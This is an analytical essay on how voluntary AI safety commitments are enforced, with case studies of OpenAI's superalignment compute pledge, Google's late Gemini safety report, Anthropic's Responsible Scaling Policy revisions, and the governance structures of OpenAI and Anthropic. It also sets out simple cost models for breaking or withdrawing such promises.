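A duty to disclose prevents companies from staying silent, but privacy law shows that the duty has to be specific. In 2004, California began requiring commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy, but a company could comply with a policy that reserved broad rights to share the data. For AI models, a law could require a short form with each release stating who outside the company tested the model, on what dates, with what access, and whether the tester could publish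 freely. If no outsider had tested the model, the company would have to write "none".

Every answer on the form would be a statement of existing fact, so a false one would be far easier to prove than a broken aspiration. An honest company would also no longer take on extra legal risk by being the only one to give details. SB 53's required summaries, backed by its ban on false statements, already do part of this. Asking for the number of days and the level of access would also expose a company that hired a friendly evaluator for an afternoon to avoid writing "none". The form would not require anyone to test a model, however, and some customers would ignore it.

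## Reputation as the only sanction

Most safety pledges have no contract, insurance policy or statute behind them, and deception law covers only part of what they promise. When a company breaks such a pledge, the sanction S is zero and the only cost is the reputational loss, R. R was $50 million in earlier examples, with no account of who would impose it.

A breach damages a company only if somebody notices it, traces it to the right company, cares, and can withdraw something the company values. Suppose Example AI earns $10 billion a year from consumers and breaks a safety promise that would have cost $400 million to keep. If 40 percent of its customers hear about the breach, half of those blame the right company, a fifth of those care and a quarter of those cancel, the company loses 1 percent of its customers, or $100 million a year. If they come back after two months, it loses about $17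 million. Both losses are far smaller than the cost of keeping the promise.

### Who can punish a company

Employees are the most likely to notice a breach, and experienced researchers are hard to replace. But they often own shares that gain value if the company beats its competitors, and they may lose money by speaking out. They don't always use their power against management. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled and he got his job back.

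Customers see the product but not the tests behind it. A consumer can cancel a chatbot subscription in a minute, but a business that has built its software around one model may need months to switch. Many safety promises also protect people who aren't customers.

Investors usually gain from a fast release, so they have little reason to punish a breach unless it leads to a lawsuit, an accident or the loss of a market. Legislators, unlike customers, can turn a broken promise into a legal duty, but they act slowly and have to persuade their colleagues. Rival firms can advertise that they kept a promise the company broke, but they have good reason to keep quiet if they broke it too.

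### What the scorecards measure

All of these groups depend on someone tracking whether companies keep their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's eight commitments. The commitments included no test for whether a company had fulfilled them, so the researchers turned the wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

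Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September. Apple signed alone in July 2024. Early signatories had a little longer to publish evidence, but the researchers suspect the commitments suited their businesses better. Some later signatories do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

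That promise had the lowest scores. The study gives two averages for it, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, which differ only because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in a table. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated content scored highest, at 92 percent, largely because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically.

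A zero means that the researchers found no public proof of compliance, which does not establish a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. A point can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. OpenAI received a point for advancing safety research, although it had dissolved its superalignment team that year. The researchers also could not tell what any company would have done without signing.

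Developers have also scored poorly on later scorecards. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade seven developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and none scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index had changed its questions and its list of companies in between. These scores make companies easier to compare, but an overall grade doesn't show which promises a company broke.

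### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's 2023 superalignment pledge is harder to check than it seems, because it gives a number but leaves unclear who would get the computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years, to the problem of controlling superintelligence. Its introduction mentions the new team, then dedicates the computing power "to this effort". In the main text, OpenAI calls the team its chief research bet but expects many other teams to contribute. A lawyer could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI never promised the team the 20 percent, even though a reader could reasonably conclude that it had.

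The evidence of a breach came from insiders. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI instead gave the team a much smaller share through its ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

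A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarises, put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1 to 2 percent, the same as Florida's complaint. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better chips for profitable work. The percentage is hard to interpret because OpenAI's computing power was growing. If the total had tripled since July 2023, 2 percent of the new total would equal 6 percent of the old one. That would be slightly ahead of schedule if the team was due 5 percent a year, but clearly too little if it was due 20 percent every year.

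OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. They did not say how much computing power the team had received.

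Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members. Fortune (2024) lists eight later departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. The departures were a real penalty, and they hurt OpenAI's ability to do safety research as much as its profits. OpenAI kept the chips and continued to grow.

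The public also didn't learn of the problem for ten months. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Even an unused threat can keep a breach secret and so protect the company's reputation.

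### Google's late safety report

Outsiders noticed Google's lapse almost immediately. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three promises the company had made. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. That October it committed to a G7 code with a similar reporting duty. At Seoul in May 2024, it promised to report its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in assessing them.

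Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually describes safety tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes what followed. On 3 April a Google executive explained that the release was "experimental". The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and did not mention outside testers. A longer version on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them. According to TIME, this version was 17 pages long and described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

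On 29 August, 63 British legislators signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their work.

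According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the public release. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the release decision. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

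Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is at issue. The reporting clauses that critics quote contain no deadline, so a late report is weak evidence of a breach. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of the promise to assess models before deployment. Its charge is stronger on the promise to explain the role of governments, because Google did not answer journalists who asked about that in April, though Google could reply that it eventually explained.

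The letter led to neither a fine nor a law. Many of its signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and the British government was in no hurry to act. TIME notes that Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

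Google did publish a model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on launch day in November 2025. The criticism may have helped, but Google had also signed the European code of practice by then.

Google said it had finished its safety tests before the release, so keeping the promise would only have required writing them up. The risk to its reputation was not enough to make it do so. One reason may be that customers who wanted to punish Google would have had few better alternatives. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool released that February, 22 days late, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 just as thin as Google's. xAI had released no report at all on Grok 4 by the time of the letter.

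### Customers and the defence contracts

Customers had a clear choice between two AI companies in early 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use on 26 February, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department the following night. On 28 February, American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the previous day, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. American downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent on the 28th, and Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the country.

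Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added contract language against domestic surveillance of Americans. Reputation worked as a sanction here because the news was widely reported, two named companies had made opposite choices, many people cared about surveillance, and they could act by deleting one app and installing another.

It is much less clear whether the switching lasted. Sensor Tower's percentages compare one day with the day before. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a 295 percent rise raises that to about four in a thousand, and some of those people will return within the month. Anthropic also said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but it had run advertisements during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, so the dispute can't explain all of that growth. A lasting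 effect would appear in subscription renewals months later, which app-store rankings don't record.

The episode is also only weak evidence that customers enforce safety frameworks. Anthropic's new customers had responded to a public fight about surveillance and weapons, and they did not seem to mind that the company dropped its implied promise to pause in the same week. A missed evaluation or an underfunded research team is harder for customers to understand than that fight was.

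### Does recruitment spread good practices?

Amodei has argued that competition for staff can make the whole industry safer. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he cited interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it early, and some researchers joined for that reason. Amodei encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then built interpretability teams too, so Anthropic lost an advantage but everyone else benefited.

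The order of events often fits this account. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Researchers do change labs, as Leike and Schulman did. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

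None of this isolates the effect of safety on recruitment. Engineers also choose jobs for the pay, interesting work and former colleagues, and Anthropic was growing very fast. Governments were asking for safety frameworks by early 2024, which could also explain why companies wrote them. Testing Amodei's claim properly would require comparing job offers that differ in the employer's safety practices but not in pay, or finding companies that changed their practices after losing candidates.

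The superalignment pledge is evidence against relying on recruits to enforce a company's commitments. Leike later said that the pledge had been effective at retaining staff. OpenAI therefore benefited as soon as it announced the pledge, and suffered only when researchers found out how much computing power they were actually getting. Candidates can read a safety framework before accepting a job, but they can't check how chips will be allocated next year.

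Companies also copy one another in backing away from commitments, and four of the largest developers have weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Recruitment may well spread practices that are visible and fairly easy, like publishing a framework or funding a research team, but it has not stopped companies from dropping the promise to pause, which is the most demanding. Even in the case of embedded evaluators, OpenAI copied Anthropic's announcement more fully than Anthropic's terms of access.

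### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies tried to protect a shared reputation decades earlier. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the public grew suspicious of the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. At first the programme didn't require outside checks that members followed the codes, and it had no explicit penalty for those that didn't.

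Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants have to report their toxic releases to the government, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

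Members polluted more than comparable companies before the programme started, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Poor performers could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive improvements to others.

Companies choose whether to join a trade association, so members and non-members may have differed in ways that emissions data don't capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used methods designed to deal with this and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its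 own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. On this evidence, voluntary codes work best where companies already have their own reasons to comply. Many frontier AI risks are closer to pollution, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

The association later changed its name to the American Chemistry Council and made certification by outside auditors compulsory, with the first round due by the end of 2005. Members could no longer just declare that they followed the codes. However, the auditors certify a company's management system, not its pollution, so a company with excellent procedures for recording emissions could be certified even if those emissions were too high. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their result does not cover the certified programme.

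Outside certification can fail if the company picks and pays the certifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the true level. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Unlike the factories, AI companies making voluntary pledges often face no real regulator, but an industry body could choose and pay auditors the same way.

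### Making a breach easier to punish

A company or a critic can strengthen several links in the chain without any new law. The easiest improvement is to set a date. If Google had promised a safety report on the day anyone outside the company could first use a model, whatever it called the release, there would have been no dispute on 26 March about whether the report was due. A promise that takes years to fulfil also needs dates along the way. OpenAI could have promised its team at least 5 percent of the July 2023 total each year, measured in chip-hours, and published the figure every July. Researchers would then have known after one year whether the company was keeping its promise, instead of waiting until 2027.

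A promise should also name the person responsible for keeping it, and that person must control the resources it requires. Naming Leike would not have helped, because he was asking for the chips. Several executives took part in refusing him, so outsiders could not hold any one of them responsible. If the executive who allocated the computing power had signed an annual statement of what the team received, journalists and recruits would have known whom to question and whose word to doubt.

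Scorecards would be more useful if they tracked individual promises. The compliance study recommends that, about six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, and it praises a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments next to its actions. An outside group could combine such pages into one table that lists each promise with its due date, the evidence and the result (kept, late, broken or withdrawn). Withdrawn promises need their own label because a company could otherwise improve its record by deleting promises it was about to break. A missing report should count as late, so that a company never scores better by staying silent than by honestly reporting a failed test.

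Critics should announce what would count as failure before they know who has failed. Suppose five universities and two large customers agree that a developer fails if it publishes no safety report within 14 days of a release, and that they will then suspend new purchases of its products for six months. The developer can work out the cost in advance and has no chance to redefine "release" afterwards. The group also can't quietly excuse a company it likes. If a court might treat a joint suspension as an illegal boycott, each member should decide independently whether to suspend purchases, but they can all use the same published test.

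## Stopping a company from withdrawing the promise or changing its structure

A developer that expects to fail a published test can withdraw the promise before the test falls due. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by rewriting the policy that contained it. A company can also leave the promise in place and change the body that oversees it, as OpenAI proposed to do in 2024. Neither action breaches the promise, so the only deterrent is D, what the company loses by withdrawing lawfully.

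### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments tied to capability levels. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Karnofsky calls this promise implied, while others think it was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

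The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, made this exception much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

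Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required of Anthropic, subject to the exit | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the industry |
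| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold dropped in favour of a higher one |
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |

Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to disclose more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals, but they are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the remaining danger from its released models and the riskiest internal ones, and explains why Anthropic is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

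Anthropic must submit a report to outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 counted a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, but the Trust can declare on its own that a report is too heavily redacted.

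In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until it matches them. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay for it.

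These are the situations in which K, the cost of keeping the promise, is lowest. A leader with no close rival loses few customers by waiting, and a company whose rivals are all careful loses little by being careful too. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. It also decides for itself what the evidence shows, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

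### Who could change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust has no veto. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. California's SB 53 also requires Anthropic to publish and justify changes to its safety framework, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them. The main deterrent to withdrawing or weakening the policy is therefore bad publicity.

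Anthropic (2026) used the same procedure for three further revisions by the end of May. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, which had always been true. Version 3.2, on 29 April, was more useful to outsiders because it let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

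Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, strengthened one transparency commitment and weakened another. Anthropic must now disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic had earlier presented that wider readership as a check on excessive redaction. It said it made the change because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company.

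Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Suppose AI tools make progress three times as fast as it would be without them, but other sources of progress decline so much that the overall pace stays the same. Under the new definition, the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace of progress is not. This position is reasonable, but Anthropic chose the definition that determines when it owes the safeguards.

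### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

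Anthropic argues more broadly that one company's pause may not make anyone safer, because if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic's board could always release the company from its old policy, so the policy never bound the company in that way.

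Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They already thought an actual pause was unlikely. Still, they argue that the promise made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a worrying Risk Report will not. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without matching Anthropic's disclosure. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

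They describe three choices Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exit, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because the exit would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. A fourth choice was to keep the pause but let an outside body decide when a reckless rival justified using the exit.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0. The timing is awkward, but the change was not a hurried response to one model, since Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year. Anthropic also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage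 risks, although the policy did not yet require one.

So far Anthropic has lost some trust because of the change, but little else that outsiders can measure. It kept its existing safeguards, and by April it had met two of its Roadmap goals, including one to launch experimental security projects. Three other large developers have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's revision caused this.

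### OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI tried to protect its purpose through its corporate structure. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose founding certificate dedicated its technology to the public's benefit and ruled out private gain. A nonprofit of this kind must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue if the directors misuse them. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in control.

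On paper, few AI developers had a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's board. The directors had no duty to maximise profit and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

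The board had the legal power to act, but the employees and computing supplier it depended on wanted the opposite, and they were able to defeat it without amending a rule. A guardian in that position needs its own plan for keeping the company running after an unpopular decision, including a replacement chief executive and a supplier that has agreed in advance to stay neutral.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a larger change. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it but lose control. Former employees and charities objected. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have gone to court, negotiated with the company. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

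The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and investors no longer faced a cap on their returns. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed the conditions on which she would not object:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
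- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive its information.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

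The rule about considering only the mission goes well beyond ordinary corporate law, and safety frameworks usually lack a power to halt a release. But the committee can choose whether to use that power. The Foundation is also not fully separate from the company. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the conditions required the Foundation to have only one more director who was not on that board within a year.

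The agreement will last only as long as the attorneys general insist on it. The Harvard law scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the terms. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so he is unlikely to be receptive for now.

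### Who could enforce OpenAI's founding purpose

| Period | Who controlled OpenAI | Who could enforce its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | The nonprofit's board | The directors and the two attorneys general |
| 2019 to October 2025 | The same board, through the subsidiary | The same people, although staff and Microsoft could make a decision unworkable |
| Since October 2025 | The Foundation, through its power over directors | The Foundation, its safety committee, the attorneys general, and shareholders with a large enough stake |

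Musk tried to add donors to this list. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it roughly $38 million, and in 2024 he sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. A jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026 and found in May that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

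The result of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how fragile private enforcement can be, even for one of the richest people in the world. A company may change its structure in small steps over several years, and the deadline for suing can pass before the last step makes the harm obvious. Musk also owned a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives. A donor who wants to be able to enforce a gift's purpose should include that right in the gift's terms, require notice of any change, and have the deadline for suing run from the date of that notice.

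### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's guardian is newer and has a different weakness. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields like AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect some of the company's directors. In late 2023 it chose one of five directors. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, reports that its appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, seven weeks after the board approved version 3.0.

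The trustees do not run the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The Trust could still remove the chief executive indirectly, by replacing the directors it elects with people willing to dismiss him, since a board majority can ordinarily do that. But those directors also have duties to shareholders and may not vote as the trustees hoped. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

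A supermajority of stockholders can overrule the trustees by amending the Trust and its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the Trust's legal designers, describes this as a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority grows over time, because the company will need firmer commitments as its technology becomes more powerful. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because early mistakes are easy to fix and D rises with the stakes.

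*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that outsiders could not judge the failsafe, which lets a supermajority of investors abolish the Trust, without knowing how large the supermajority was or who held the votes. If a few big investors could reach it together, they could abolish the Trust whenever it became expensive. The essay also questions who would enforce the Trust's terms. According to the designers, the company can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but these are the people the Trust is supposed to restrain. Fortune describes a paper that nevertheless prefers Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, while noting that a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust.

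### What the share offering changes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus for a public share offering. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
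| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

The founders' share gives Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time and will help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that each founder still involved has one vote on how to use the share. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide any general matter that needs a simple majority.

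This protects Anthropic's promises from investors who might press it to release models faster, but not from the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust's survival depends on how employees would vote in a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Many employees joined because they care about safety, but they also own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. The financial pressure could be severe, because Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would make a long pause very expensive.

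The filing makes it easier for Anthropic to keep a costly promise if it wants to. It tells investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, quotes a similar warning that the company's decisions may conflict with its financial interests. A shareholder who loses money when Anthropic holds back a model will find it hard to claim that the company didn't disclose the risk.

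Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the company's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once. This safeguard is weaker if the Trust's stock ceases to exist or passes to someone not committed to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), but the protection this gives would depend on how well the law enforces those provisions.

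### Why few people can enforce a public benefit duty

Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in it, and the attorney general has no general role like the one she has with charities.

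Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests. In an unlisted company, the claimants must own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The Standard puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, claimants would need shares worth $30 billion before listing but only $2 million afterwards, so a charity or a wealthy critic could then buy enough shares to sue.

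Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgement would approve it. Suppose Example AI's board reads a report on the dangers of a new model, discusses it for two hours, and releases the model because a rival is about to do the same. A court would almost certainly accept that decision. It would probably also accept a decision to wait, so the duty legally protects directors who choose to be cautious but doesn't require them to be.

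The company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote of the shares for this, but now a simple majority is enough unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough under the default rule, but the board, where Trust appointees hold a majority, would have to propose the change first.

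### Making withdrawal expensive

A designer can raise D one protection at a time, as the case of Example AI shows. Keeping its promise to wait six months for an outside assessment costs the company $400 million, while withdrawing the promise costs it $20 million in bad press.

Start with a notice period, during which the promise stays in force. If the cost of waiting builds up evenly over 180 days, then N days' notice makes the cost of withdrawal, in millions of dollars,

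D = 20 + 400 × N / 180

D is about $87 million with 30 days' notice and $220 million with 90 days, and it reaches $400 million at 171 days. A notice period therefore has to last almost as long as the delay the company is trying to escape.

Example AI can get round the notice period by giving notice early. If it gives notice when training begins, and training takes 150 days, only 30 days of the notice period remain when the model is ready, and D is back to $87 million. Delayed effect prevents this by exempting models already in training from any change. Example AI would then have to withdraw the promise before it knew how capable the model was or how close its rivals were.

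Neither protection works if the company can freely change the amendment rule. It could cut the notice period to one day on Monday and withdraw the promise on Wednesday. The rule has to cover changes to the rule itself, and someone other than the company has to be able to enforce it, which usually means putting it in a contract, charter or deed.

| Protection | How it raises D | Who could still remove it | Risk of locking in a mistake |
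|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The company bears the burden while it waits | The board, unless the rule covers itself | Low, because every error has an end date |
| Outside consent | The company must persuade or compensate someone | The consenting party | High if that party is slow or ill-informed |
| Delayed effect | The current model cannot escape | The board, by relabelling a model as new | Moderate, since one model keeps a bad rule |
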